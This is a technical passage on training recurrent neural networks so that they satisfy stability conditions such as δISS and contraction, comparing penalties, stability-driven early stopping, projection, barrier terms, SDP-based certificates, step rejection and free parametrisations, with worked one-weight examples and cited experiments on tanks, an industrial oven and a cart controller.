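How large does $\rho$ have to be? Suppose a model has a single weight $a$, the data favour $a = 1.2$ through the loss $(a-1.2)^2$, and stability requires $|a| < 1$. With a margin of 0.05, the penalty starts at 0.95:

$$J(a) = (a-1.2)^2 + \rho\,\max\{|a| - 0.95,\ 0\}$$

For $a > 0.95$, the derivative of the loss is $2(a-1.2) + \rho$, which is zero at $a = 1.2 - \rho/2$. With $\rho = 0.01$ the minimizer is 1.195, and the model fails the stability condition almost as badly as it would without a penalty. The minimizer drops below 1 once $\rho$ exceeds 0.4 and reaches 0.95 at $\rho = 0.5$. It stays there for every larger $\rho$, because the penalty is zero below 0.95 and the data term pushes $a$ back up.

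The critical value of 0.5 is the slope of the data term at the threshold, or how fast the prediction loss would fall as $a$ moved past it. A linear penalty has to rise by at least this much per unit of violation.

A squared penalty, $\rho \max\{|a| - 0.95,\ 0\}^2$, never brings $a$ all the way down to the threshold. Its slope is zero at 0.95, where the data loss is still decreasing in $a$, so the minimum lies slightly above the threshold, at $a = 0.95 + 0.25/(1+\rho)$.

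| $\rho$ | Minimum with linear penalty | Minimum with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.195 | 1.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.117 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.952 |

With the squared penalty at $\rho = 10$, the minimum of the penalized loss lies past the penalty's threshold but inside the stability limit. Without a margin, the threshold would be at 1 and the minimum would lie outside the limit for every finite $\rho$. A linear penalty also needs a margin, because a minimum at exactly 1 does not satisfy $|a| < 1$.

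The warm start of De Carli and colleagues uses a squared violation but avoids this difficulty, because it has no data term to pull the weights outwards.

Even when the minimum is inside the stable region, individual updates can move the weight outside it. For example, the linear penalty with $\rho = 1$ is zero at $a = 0.949$, where the gradient is $2(0.949 - 1.2) = -0.502$. With a step size of 0.2, the next value is 1.049, which violates the condition. The penalty applies at this value, and the following step returns $a$ to 0.910. The weight eventually alternates between 0.8875 and 1.0125, so half of all iterations violate the condition, although the minimum is at 0.95.

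A larger $\rho$ makes this worse. With $\rho = 10$, the step from 1.049 takes the weight to −0.89. The weight needs four more steps to get back to 0.93, and the next one takes it over the limit again. A smaller step size helps. If the step size is below 0.1, a step that starts at or below 0.95 cannot reach 1, so any overshoot stays within the margin.

A squared penalty has no kink at the threshold, but gradient descent still settles at the minimum only if the step size is below $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.09 at $\rho = 10$.

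The same thing happens in real networks. De Carli and colleagues trained MGUs with both a warm start and a penalty. These networks began inside the stable region, so the median run, which failed the condition in 15% of epochs, must have left the region during training.

### Saving only the networks that pass

A certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, regardless of the earlier weights in training. Stability-driven early stopping relies on this. Ordinary early stopping periodically tests the network on separate validation data and returns the weights with the lowest error. The stability-driven version also requires the returned weights to satisfy the stability condition.

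The program of De Carli and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Store the starting weights, and set the best validation error so far to infinity.
2. After every epoch, compute the prediction error on the validation data, without the penalty.
3. If this error is lower than the best one so far and every layer satisfies the δISS condition, store the current weights and their error.
4. After the last epoch, return the stored weights.

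Because the best error starts at infinity, the program stores the first network that passes, however inaccurate it is.

If no checkpoint passes, a run with a warm start returns its certified but untrained starting weights. Without a warm start, the returned network is neither trained nor certified, so the program needs to check for this case at the end and report it. De Carli and colleagues found a δISS network in all their experiments with stability-promoting methods. For runs that fail, they suggest trying a different initialisation, a larger $\rho$ or different training settings.

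Whether the program saves a stable network also depends on when it checks the condition. In the one-weight problem, a program that checks every second step could find the weight at 1.0125 every time and save nothing. A program that checks every step saves the weight 0.8875, which has a prediction loss of 0.098, compared with 0.063 at the threshold. Real training is less regular, but frequent checks and a falling learning rate both improve the chance of saving a good network inside the stable region.

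The check can use a different condition from the penalty. For an MGU, the program could penalise the simpler MGU condition but check each network against the milder GRU condition. The MGU in the earlier example, which lost its certificate after one update, would then have kept it. An LMI that takes too long to solve after every update can also serve as the check, because the program only has to solve it for networks that would improve on the stored one.

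Some programs use the condition to decide when to stop training instead of which weights to save. In their survey, Bonassi and colleagues recommend a stopping rule that takes the stability inequality into account. Such a rule needs a limit on the number of epochs, because if $\rho$ is too small, the condition may never hold and training would not end. The program also has to return the final weights or check that any earlier weights it returns satisfy the condition, since a network from an earlier epoch may have a lower validation error and still fail it.

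### Experiments with tanks and an oven

Bonassi and colleagues tested a penalty in their 2020–21 work on GRUs, using a simulated system of four connected water tanks fed by two pumps. The network had to predict two of the four water levels from the pump flows, without measurements of the other two. It had three layers of seven units, and they trained it on 20 experiments of 1,500 time steps each.

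The penalty depends on each layer's residual, which is positive when the layer violates the δISS condition and negative when it satisfies it. Above −0.05, the penalty grows by 0.0002 per unit of residual. Below −0.05, the slope is a hundred times smaller, so the penalty still weakly pushes the residual down when a layer satisfies the condition by more than 0.05. Training stopped once all layers satisfied the condition and the validation error no longer fell.

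The penalised network reached an average fit of 97.05% on five test experiments, compared with 97.21% for a network trained without the penalty. (A fit of 100% is perfect, and always predicting the average level gives 0%.) The penalised network needed 640 epochs instead of 383. Bonassi and colleagues explain that early in training the penalty was about as large as the prediction error, so the algorithm reduced the residual even when that made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

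All residuals of the penalised network ended below −0.05, while those of the other network were above 3,000. The factor $1 + e^x$ inflates the larger residuals, so they don't show that the network is thousands of times less stable. If the recurrent norm of the update gate is 5 and the candidate bound is close to 1, a row sum of 7.1 in that gate is enough to produce a residual of about 3,000.

A weight as small as 0.0002 was enough because dropping the stability condition barely reduced the error. The validation error was 0.00034 with the penalty and 0.00032 without it, a difference of 0.00002, and exceeding the penalty's threshold by 0.1 adds that much to the loss. In the one-weight problem, violating the condition reduces the error much more, and even $\rho = 0.01$ is not enough.

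Bonassi and colleagues conclude that the condition does not harm accuracy when the plant itself is δISS. The experiment supports this only weakly. They compare one network of each kind, so a difference of 0.16 percentage points could come from the random starting weights. They also judged the plant to be δISS from 2,000 random simulations, which do not prove that it is.

In 2025, De Carli and colleagues used a penalty when training an LSTM on real data from a shrink tunnel, an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. The LSTM predicts 12 temperatures from seven inputs, including the heater settings, the mains voltage and the fan speed. They penalised violations of the ISS condition based on the infinity norm, set both the penalty weight and the margin to 0.05, and checked the network every 25 iterations. The penalty does not act on the output gate's weights, because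 they do not appear in the condition. They expect this to make training more stable, but did not test it separately.

Both the penalised LSTM and a penalised GRU satisfied their ISS conditions, while the same architectures trained without a penalty did not. The penalised networks also predicted the temperatures better, which De Carli and colleagues take as a sign that promoting stability helps a network generalise. This is plausible, since limiting the weights can reduce overfitting, and the networks had between 78,000 and 891,000 parameters but only nine experiments to train on.

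But the comparison favours the penalised networks, because De Carli and colleagues chose the layer sizes and learning rates that worked best with the penalty and reused them without it. They also tested on a single experiment, so all 12 temperatures come from one run of one oven. A fair comparison would tune each method separately and use several test runs.

Training in this work ends when the validation error has not improved for more than 20 checks, or after 2,500 iterations. The first criterion does not depend on stability, so a run could end after about 500 iterations without improvement even if no network had yet satisfied the stability condition.

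Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, trained 100 plain tanh networks on simulated data from three connected tanks. They needed stable networks to bound how much an error in the inputs or initial state can change the output. For an unstable network, this bound can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

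Their penalty rises steeply when the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix exceeds 1 and has a much smaller slope below 1. Training stops only when the validation error has not improved for ten epochs and the norm is below 1. This stopping rule is essential because the penalty has no margin. With the threshold at 1, the minimum of the one-weight problem is exactly 1 whenever the steep slope is at least 0.4, and a weak slope below the threshold does not move it. A network can still stop below 1 because the updates keep crossing the threshold.

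A norm of 0.999 would satisfy this rule, but it guarantees only that an error in the initial state falls to 1% of its size within about 4,600 steps. In the trained networks, such errors seem to have shrunk much faster. Hamelbeck and Schiffer searched for the inputs and initial states that changed the output most, and found that the sensitivity levelled off after about ten steps. They trained no networks without the penalty, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed to this result.

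### Choosing the penalty weight and the margin

These experiments use quite different settings.

| Network | Property | Slope above the threshold | Slope below it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, four tanks | δISS | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |
| LSTM, shrink tunnel | ISS | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tanh network, three tanks | Contraction | Steep | Shallow | 0 |
| MGU, all datasets | δISS | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

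The weights in different rows are hard to compare because the effect of $\rho$ depends on the scale of the prediction error. If rescaling the outputs makes the squared error 100 times larger, $\rho$ must also be 100 times larger to have the same effect. With Adam, multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes almost nothing, so only the ratio of penalty to error matters.

Bonassi and colleagues advise keeping the penalty weight $\rho$ small enough for the prediction error to take priority. De Carli and colleagues chose theirs by trial, balancing training speed against how well the penalty enforced stability. It is sensible to start with a small $\rho$ and increase it if no checkpoint satisfies the stability condition. If the network repeatedly moves in and out of the stable region, reducing the learning rate or widening the margin is likely to help more than increasing $\rho$.

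The margin also affects how fast the certified network forgets its initial state. In a single-layer MGU, the left-hand side $D$ bounds the factor by which the gap between two runs shrinks per step. When fitting the data pushes $D$ up, training tends to end near the threshold, so $\mu = 0.01$ gives a certified factor of about 0.99. An error in the initial state then falls to 1% of its original size within 459 steps, which is more than an hour at the 10-second steps of the pH dataset that De Carli and colleagues use. With $\mu = 0.05$, it does so within 90 steps, or 15 minutes.

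However, the penalty's margin does not guarantee this rate, because the check before saving requires only $D < 1$, so a network with $D = 0.999$ would pass. An engineer who needs a specific rate should also check $D$ against $1-\mu$. A wider margin restricts the weights more, which matters most for the MGU, where the condition already limits the gate to a narrow range.

For small networks, a solver for constrained problems makes $\rho$ unnecessary. In 2019, Bonassi and colleagues used MATLAB's fmincon to train a five-cell LSTM with the two ISS inequalities as explicit constraints. The network reached a fit of 98% on validation data from a simulated acid-neutralisation process. It has about 150 weights, but the LSTM for the shrink tunnel has over 500 times as many, and general-purpose solvers become slow at that size.

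*Position* (2025) argues against using fixed penalty weights in deep learning. Its main objection is that the weight determines which problem the training solves, so finding the right one requires repeated training. In one experiment, no weight in a sweep over six orders of magnitude hit the constraint's 70% target exactly. The closest one that satisfied the constraint gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts the weight during training. The objection has less force for a linear penalty that is zero inside the stable region. In the one-weight problem, every $\rho$ from 0.5 upwards gives the same minimum, and the engineer only needs to stay below a limit, not hit a target exactly. But for a real network, nobody knows the critical value of $\rho$ in advance.

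The alternative treats $\rho$ as a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the network violates the constraint and falls while it satisfies it:

$$\rho \leftarrow \max\{\rho + \eta\,(a - 0.95),\ 0\}$$

The loss now contains the term $\rho\,(a - 0.95)$ whether $a is above or below 0.95. In the one-weight problem, with $\eta$ and the step size for $a$ both set to 0.2, $a$ settles at 0.95 and $\rho$ automatically settles at its critical value, 0.5. *Position* recommends a more elaborate update that damps oscillations in harder problems, and reports that its step size is easier to tune than a penalty weight.

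But this does not keep the weight inside the stable region during training. Starting from $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, the weight exceeds 1 at the third step, before $\rho$ has begun to rise, and falls back below 1 only at the nineteenth.

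## Can the weight updates be restricted so that the condition always holds?

If training starts from certified weights, a program can keep the network certified throughout training by correcting, shortening or rejecting every update that would break the condition. The correction takes a few additions per weight for some conditions and requires solving an optimisation problem after every step for others. Corrections that need little computation often enforce a condition that is stricter or weaker than the one the engineer wanted.

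For a model trained offline on recorded data, only the returned weights need a certificate, so it is enough to save a checkpoint that has one. A certificate at every step matters more when the network controls a real machine while it learns.

### Projection after each step

Projection replaces weights outside an allowed set by the nearest weights inside it. Training takes an ordinary gradient step and then applies the projection $\Pi$:

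$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\theta - \tau\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

In the earlier one-weight problem, $a = 1.2$ fits the data best, but stability requires $|a| < 1$. With a step size of 0.2 and projection onto $|a| \le 0.99$, a weight that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.78, 0.95 and then 0.99, where it stays. It never leaves the stable region, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

For the plain tanh network, Miller and Hardt enforce the norm test $\|W\|_2 < 1$. After every update they compute the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the factors by which $W$ stretches different directions. They reduce every factor of 1 or more to just below 1 and multiply the three matrices back together. With a fixed cap such as 0.99, the result is the allowed matrix closest to $W$, measured by the sum of squared changes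 to its entries.

A simpler correction divides the whole matrix by its norm. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) does this for one matrix of a model with an implicit layer, whose output is the solution of an equation. When the matrix's norm reaches 1, the method rescales the matrix to a norm of 0.99, which guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution. Rescaling also shrinks singular values that were already small enough. For example, singular values of 1.1 and 0.5 become 0.99 and 0.45, whereas clipping would leave the 0.5 unchanged.

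De Carli and colleagues limit the infinity norm of the MGU's candidate matrix $R_c$ to 0.99. Since this norm is the largest absolute row sum, the program can project each row separately. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry, and sets an entry to zero if the subtraction would change its sign. For example, the absolute values in the row $(0.9,\ -0.5)$ add up to 1.4, which is 0.41 too much. Each entry gives up half of the excess:

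$$(0.9,\ -0.5) \;\to\; (0.695,\ -0.295)$$

If the row had a third entry of 0.1, projection would set that entry to zero and give the same values for the other two. Projection therefore tends to remove small weights. Rescaling the original two-entry row would give $(0.636,\ -0.354)$, which keeps the proportions but is slightly farther from the original than the projected row is.

The first projection can change the weights substantially. With seven units, the absolute values in each row of the usual orthogonal starting matrix add up to about 2.2 on average. In a row with that sum, the projection shrinks every weight that stays nonzero by at least 0.17, which is as far as Adam moves a weight in about 170 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

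Miller and Hardt also constrain LSTMs by normalising rows. Their limits depend on the largest value that the forget gate can take. If this is 0.6, the recurrent row sums must be below 0.4 for the input and output gates, below 0.16 for the forget gate, and at most 0.1 for the candidate. They call these conditions "fairly restrictive". The conditions guarantee contraction only over several time steps taken together, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

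### Why the exact stable set resists projection

Projection works best on a convex set, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. In such a set the nearest point is unique, and standard algorithms can find it. The set of stable matrices is not convex. The matrix from the hand-worked certificate and its transpose are both stable, but their average is not:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12\big(A + A^\top\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 5 \\ 5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

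The average of $A$ and $A^\top$ has an eigenvalue of 5.5, so it is unstable. The same problem occurs in tanh networks. A tanh network with $A$ or $A^\top$ as its recurrent matrix is δISS, because each matrix has a diagonal $P$ that proves it. With the average as the recurrent matrix, when the two coordinates are equal, each follows $h^+ = \tanh(5.5\,h)$. This map has two nonzero fixed points, so the network is not δISS.

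Any convex set of stable matrices that contains $A$ must therefore exclude $A^\top$. The measure of distance decides which one stays. Revay and Manchester explain that the contraction condition is convex in the model for a fixed metric, and convex in the metric for a fixed model, but not in both together. Clipping singular values amounts to fixing the ordinary Euclidean metric. This excludes both matrices, and projection changes $A$ beyond recognition:

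$$A \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.99 \\ -0.02 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The projection shrinks the eigenvalues from 0.5 to about 0.16 in magnitude, so the network forgets much faster, even though it already had a certificate. If the coordinates are first rescaled with $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 200)$, the norm of $A$ is 0.966 and clipping at 0.99 doesn't change it. But few engineers know a good $P$ before training.

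The MGU's δISS condition has the same difficulty because it multiplies norms of different matrices. Take two single-unit MGUs. The first has no gate weights and a candidate weight of 1.9 on the old state. The second has a gate input weight of 1.39 and a candidate weight of 0.3 on the old state. Their left-hand sides are 0.98 and 0.99, so both satisfy the condition. An MGU whose weights are the averages of theirs has a left-hand side of 1.16 and fails.

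### What the smaller set guarantees for the MGU

De Carli and colleagues judge exact projection onto the δISS set too computationally demanding for training and use the convex set $\|R_c\|_\infty \le 0.99$ instead. Since the gate bound $s$ is below 1, every network in this set satisfies the ISS condition $s\,r < 1$. This constraint is stricter than the ISS condition, which allows $r$ up to 1.67 at $s = 0.6$.

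This set does not guarantee δISS, because it puts no limit on the gate. For example, it contains a one-unit MGU without input whose candidate has a recurrent weight of 0.99 and a bias of 0.3, and whose gate has a recurrent weight of 10 and a bias of −5. A run of this MGU that starts at 0.4 settles near 0.35, but one that starts at 0.6 settles near 0.76. The old state hardly affects the candidate below 0.5, where the gate is mostly closed, but above 0.5 the gate opens and the old state raises the candidate enough to keep the new state high.

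De Carli and colleagues combined the projection with their penalty to favour δISS. The median run satisfied the δISS condition in over 90% of epochs, compared with 80% with the penalty alone. However, predictions became clearly less accurate, and the stability check was still needed before saving a network.

Restricting the weights to a smaller convex set would guarantee δISS. One such set limits every absolute row sum to 0.2 for the gate's recurrent weights, 0.2 for the gate's input weights and bias together, and 0.75 for the candidate's recurrent weights. The gate bound is then at most 0.6, and the left-hand side of the δISS condition cannot exceed 0.99. Under the milder GRU condition, the limit for the candidate's recurrent weights could be 1.1. Enforcing each limit requires only the row projection described above. The drawback is that the gate always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, even when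 the candidate's weights are small enough to allow a wider range.

### Barriers that grow at the boundary

A barrier is a loss term that grows without limit as the weights approach the boundary from inside, whereas a penalty stays finite there, so the weights can still cross the boundary during training.

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, treat conditions of the form $M(\theta) \succ 0$, meaning that a matrix built from the weights must be positive definite. They minimise

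$$L(\theta) - \rho\,\log\det M(\theta)$$

At the boundary, an eigenvalue of $M$ reaches zero. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it also goes to zero, and $-\log\det M$ goes to infinity.

For a single weight with $|a| < 1$, one can choose $M$ so that its determinant is $1 - a^2$. The one-weight problem becomes

$$J(a) = (a-1.2)^2 - \rho\log(1-a^2)$$

The minimum lies at 0.86 for $\rho = 0.1$, at 0.98 for $\rho = 0.01$ and at 0.998 for $\rho = 0.001$. It is inside the limit for every positive $\rho$, whereas a penalty keeps it inside only if the penalty's weight exceeds a critical value. Pauli and colleagues note that lowering $\rho$ during training lets the weights approach the boundary gradually.

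The barrier alone does not stop a large step from crossing the boundary. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a step size of 1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 1.89. Halving the step gives 1.19, which is still outside the boundary, and halving it again gives 0.85, which is allowed. The program therefore has to test the new weights after each step.

Pauli and colleagues test whether $M$ is positive definite by attempting a Cholesky decomposition, which writes $M$ as $LL^\top$ with a lower triangular matrix $L$ and succeeds only if $M$ is positive definite. Checking that the determinant is positive is not enough, because two negative eigenvalues have a positive product. For example, if a tanh network has the recurrent matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.5,\ 1.5)$, the matching $M$ has two negative eigenvalues and a determinant of 1.56. The Cholesky test adds almost no computation, because the gradient of the barrier involves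 $M^{-1}$, which the program computes from the same decomposition.

Training also has to start inside the allowed set. Pauli and colleagues find a starting point by convex optimisation when the condition is an LMI. For a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, starting with small enough weights works.

The method was tested on Lipschitz limits for feedforward networks, not on the stability of a recurrent state. For these limits, $M$ has one row of blocks for the input and one for each layer. Only the blocks on the diagonal and next to it can be nonzero, because each layer connects only to its neighbours. The program can therefore factor $M$ block by block, which for ten layers of 100 units takes less than a tenth of the work of factoring the full matrix. The inverse of $M$ generally has no zero blocks, but the gradient needs only the inverse's blocks on and next to the diagonal.

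| Method, network with two layers of 10 units | Training time (ordinary training = 1) |
|---|---|
| Barrier | 1.15 to 1.30 |
| Projection after every step | 7.35 |
| Alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) | 78.7 |

ADMM switches between fitting the data and solving a constrained problem, and gradually forces the two solutions to agree. On small images of handwritten digits, with layers of 100 and 30 units, the barrier method took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training, and ADMM took 104 times as long. The two methods ran in different software, and each was compared with ordinary training in the same software, so the ratios show only the order of magnitude of the speed difference between them.

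A single recurrent layer has only about two blocks, so the banded structure saves little, but the barrier still works. Pauli and colleagues credit a similar use of barriers to earlier work by Revay, Wang and Manchester on recurrent networks.

A barrier also doesn't require convexity, so it can be used to train the weights and the metric $P$ together. Gradient descent needs only a derivative and a test of whether the condition holds. Training could in principle start near $A$ and reach $A^\top$ through smaller matrices without leaving the stable set, but the gradient may not lead it along such a path.

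For the MGU, the barrier doesn't need a matrix. If $D$ is the left-hand side of the δISS condition, adding $-\rho\log(1-D)$ to the loss creates a penalty that grows without bound as $D$ approaches 1, so its gradient pushes the weights away from the boundary. Each step is then accepted only if $D < 1$. Unlike projection onto $\|R_c\|_\infty \le 0.99$, this would preserve δISS at every accepted step.

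### Alternating training with a semidefinite program

When the condition includes an unknown matrix $P$, the training algorithm can recompute $P$ as the network changes. This requires solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem with LMIs as constraints.

A change of variables makes it convex to search for the weights and $P$ at the same time. For a linear system, the stability condition $A^\top P A \prec P$ multiplies two unknowns. Let $N = PA$. The condition is then equivalent to

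$$\begin{pmatrix} P & N^\top \\ N & P\end{pmatrix} \succ 0$$

which is linear in $P$ and $N$, and the weights are $A = P^{-1}N$. Averaging is now safe. For the matrix $A$ above use $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 200)$, and for its transpose use $P = \mathrm{diag}(200, 1)$. Averaging the two pairs $(P, N)$ gives the system matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

whose largest eigenvalue is 0.55. Revay and Manchester's implicit form of a recurrent network gains its convexity in a similar way.

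Junnarkar and colleagues (2022) use this idea for network controllers. They replace the network's weights and its certificate with one set of new variables. After each reinforcement learning gradient step, an SDP projects these variables back into the certified set, so every controller that training produces stabilises the model of the plant. For linear plants, the change of variables excludes no controller that the original condition would accept.

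Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, skip the projection when they can:

1. Take a reinforcement learning step, which gives new weights $\theta'$.
2. Search for a certificate for $\theta'$. With the weights fixed, this is a convex problem. If a certificate exists, keep $\theta'$ unchanged.
3. Otherwise, convert $\theta'$ to the new variables and project them with an SDP. This gives a certificate for some nearby controller.
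4. Keep that certificate fixed and find the weights closest to $\theta'$ that it covers. Continue training from there.

The last step is necessary because distances in the new variables differ from distances between weights, so the nearest pair $(P, N)$ may correspond to a controller that is farther from $\theta'$ than necessary.

The method was tested in simulation on a flexible rod on a moving cart, using a controller with two states and 16 tanh units. The certificate had to guarantee a disk margin, which means the loop stays stable when the strength and timing of the control signal vary simultaneously within set limits. With the chosen margin, the loop remains stable if the cart responds up to 43% more strongly or 30% more weakly than the model predicts. The certified network reached a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. Network controllers without a guarantee reached about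 3,000, while a linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1,500.

Each figure is an average of only three runs. The certified network was trained at half the learning rate of the others to make its training steadier, so slower training could explain part of the gap to the unconstrained networks. The certificate applies to a simpler model that treats the rod as rigid.

Changing the weights while a machine is running can be unsafe even with a certificate at every training step. Each certificate guarantees stability only for a fixed set of weights, and switching between two stable systems can be unstable. For example, if a system alternates between $A$ and $A^\top$ at every time step, some states grow about a hundredfold every two steps. This cannot happen if the same Lyapunov function works for all the weights in use, so a controller that learns on the machine should keep $P$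 fixed between resets.

### Shortening or rejecting a step

The simplest restriction is to test each update before accepting it. If the optimiser proposes adding $\Delta$ to the current weights $\theta$, the program tests $\theta + \Delta$, then $\theta + \Delta/2$, then $\theta + \Delta/4$ and so on, and accepts the first weights that pass. If none passes after a set number of attempts, it keeps the old weights. Since the first network has a certificate and the program accepts only certified networks, every network during training has a certificate.

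This works for any condition that a computer can test, convex or not. For example, the MGU that lost its certificate in one update would have kept it with half of that update, which brings the gate's largest row sum to 0.60 and the left-hand side to 0.96.

Pauli and colleagues mention a line search for the largest allowed step as an alternative, but consider it more computationally demanding and use small, decreasing step sizes in practice. For the MGU, checking the condition takes little computation because it needs only row sums. With an LMI, the program can first test the new weights with the old $P$, which takes one Cholesky decomposition, and search for a new $P$ only if that test fails.

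This method can stop training at the boundary. Suppose the weight $a$ has to stay below 0.99 and is now at 0.9895. A second weight $b$ has no limit and is far from its best value. Each proposed update would raise both by 0.001. As $a$ gets closer to its limit, the program has to shorten the first update to a quarter, the next to an eighth, and so on. However long training continues, $b$ can then move by at most 0.0005 in total. Projection would hold $a$ at its limit and let $b$ keep changing.

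Treating groups of weights separately avoids part of this. The MGU's δISS condition does not contain the output weights, so the program can always update those in full. The condition also applies to each layer on its own, so a layer at its boundary need not limit updates to the others. Within a layer, a barrier helps by turning the weights away before they reach the boundary.

### Adam at the boundary

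Projection works less well with Adam than one might expect. Adam divides an average of recent gradients by their typical size, so steady gradients move all weights by about the same amount. Row projection then subtracts the same amount from each weight.

If the absolute values in a row $(a, b)$ can sum to at most 0.99 and the loss is $(a-2)^2 + (b-0.5)^2$, the best allowed point is $(0.99,\ 0)$. At $(0.6,\ 0.39)$, increasing $a$ reduces the loss much more than increasing $b$ does. From there, plain gradient descent with projection and a step size of 0.1 reaches the best point in five steps. But once Adam's averages have settled, it raises both weights by 0.001, the projection subtracts 0.001 from each, and the row stays at $(0.6,\ 0.39)$, where the loss is 1.97, compared with 1.27 at the best point.

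In real training the gradients are noisy, which breaks the tie. Adam then moves the weights with the steadiest gradients furthest, and these are not always the ones that reduce the loss most. De Carli and colleagues use Adam, so they call their method projected gradient-based optimisation rather than projected gradient descent. Miller and Hardt avoid the problem by using plain stochastic gradient descent. Another remedy is to measure distance in the projection with Adam's scaling, so that the projection changes weights with small gradients more. In the example, $a$ would then grow and $b$ would shrink, as they should.

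Momentum also delays a weight's return from the boundary. With Adam's usual setting, the average gradient keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so if a steady outward gradient suddenly reverses, the weight does not move inwards until the seventh step. Projection holds the weight in place for the first six steps, while a program that rejects steps may reject all six.

A barrier makes the gradient very large near the boundary. Adam scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients, which typically decays by a factor of 0.999 per step. After a single gradient 100 times larger than usual, the following steps are only about 30% of their normal size, and the step size takes about 2,300 steps to recover to 70%. Lowering $\rho$ slowly and keeping the early steps small makes such spikes less likely.

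### Cost as the network grows

An ordinary gradient step for a recurrent layer takes time proportional to the number of weights, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the time. The running times of the corrections grow at different rates.

| Work added to each step | Increase when the number of units doubles |
|---|---|
| Row projection, or testing the MGU condition | About 4 times |
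| Clipping singular values | 8 times |
| Cholesky test and barrier gradient, without banded structure | 8 times |
| SDP over all recurrent weights, general-purpose solver | Up to 64 times |

Clipping singular values is fast enough for most recurrent networks used in engineering. The gradient computation has to process every time step in the batch, whereas the singular value decomposition is done once per update. The decomposition starts to take up most of the computing time only when the network has more units than the batch has time steps. In De Carli and colleagues' pH experiment, which used seven units and sequences of 2,000 steps, either correction would take a negligible share of the training time.

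SDPs become impractical much sooner as networks grow. In a layer with 100 units, the recurrent matrix alone has 10,000 unknown entries, and a general-purpose solver may need around a trillion operations per iteration. Pauli and colleagues observed this effect in their small example, where projection time grew orders of magnitude faster than the time for the barrier method. The controller for the flexible rod had only about 360 weights, and its SDP used a matrix with 22 rows. For a network of that size, it is reasonable to solve an SDP whenever the certificate fails. A network with hundreds of units needs a condition that the program can check with row sums or a single matrix decomposition.

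## Can a network be built so that every choice of weights is stable?

Yes, the program can train other numbers instead of the weights and compute the weights from them, using a formula whose result always satisfies the stability condition. Such a formula is called a free parametrisation. Training then needs no penalty, projection or check. But someone has to find a suitable formula for each architecture, and some formulas cannot produce every stable network.

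### One weight

For a single weight $a$, one such formula is

$$a = \exp(-\exp(v))$$

The inner exponential is positive for every $v$, so $a$ always lies between 0 and 1. In the one-weight problem from the earlier sections, $a = 1.2$ fits the data best, but stability requires $|a| < 1$. Gradient descent on $v$, starting from $a = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.2, takes $a$ to 0.989 after 1,000 steps and 0.9988 after 10,000. So $a$ never crosses the limit, but it approaches it slowly, whereas projection reached its cap of 0.99 in three steps.

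The slope of the formula explains the slowness. It is about 0.047 in size at $v = -3$, where $a$ is 0.951, and 0.0025 at $v = -6$, where $a$ is 0.9975. The slope counts twice, because it shrinks the gradient that reaches $v$ and also shrinks the effect of $v$ on $a$. At $v = -6$, a plain gradient step therefore moves $a$ only about six millionths as far as it would if the program trained $a$ directly. (In a real recurrent model, the loss often becomes more sensitive to $a$ as $a$ approaches 1, which offsets part of this.)

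Adam removes the first of the two effects because each update moves $v$ by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, going from $v = -3$ to $v = -6$ takes 3,000 training steps. The state decays to 37% of its value in $e^{-v}$ time steps, so this change lengthens the memory from 20 time steps to 403. If Adam trained $a$ directly, it would make the same change in about 46 training steps, but three more would take $a$ past 1.

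The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit numbers, $a$ rounds to exactly 1 once $v$ falls below about −17.

*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) calls a parametrisation complete if it reaches practically every model with the desired property. The formula above is not complete for $|a| < 1$ because it misses the negative weights, but $a = \tanh(v)$ reaches every weight in that range.

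### A matrix of weights

The plain tanh network with recurrent matrix $W$ is δISS if a diagonal matrix $P$ certifies it. A free parametrisation for this condition is

$$W = T^{-1} K\, T, \qquad K = \frac{V}{1+\|V\|_2}, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(e^{t_1}, \dots, e^{t_n})$$

where the matrix $V$ and the numbers $t_i$ are free. Dividing by $1 + \|V\|_2$ keeps the norm of $K$ below 1, and $T$ rescales the units. The certificate is $P = T^2$.

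This formula can produce both the matrix $A$ with the entry 10 and its transpose, using $T = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 14.1)$ for one and $T = \mathrm{diag}(14.1,\ 1)$ for the other. The convex set used for projection had to exclude at least one of them, because their average is unstable. Here the program adjusts the free numbers, which can take any values, and never averages the weights themselves.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

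Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do the same for a much larger class of models. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) with state $x$, input $u$ and output $y$ has the form

$$x^+ = Ax + B_1 w + B_2 u + b_x, \qquad y = C_2 x + D_{21} w + D_{22} u + b_y$$

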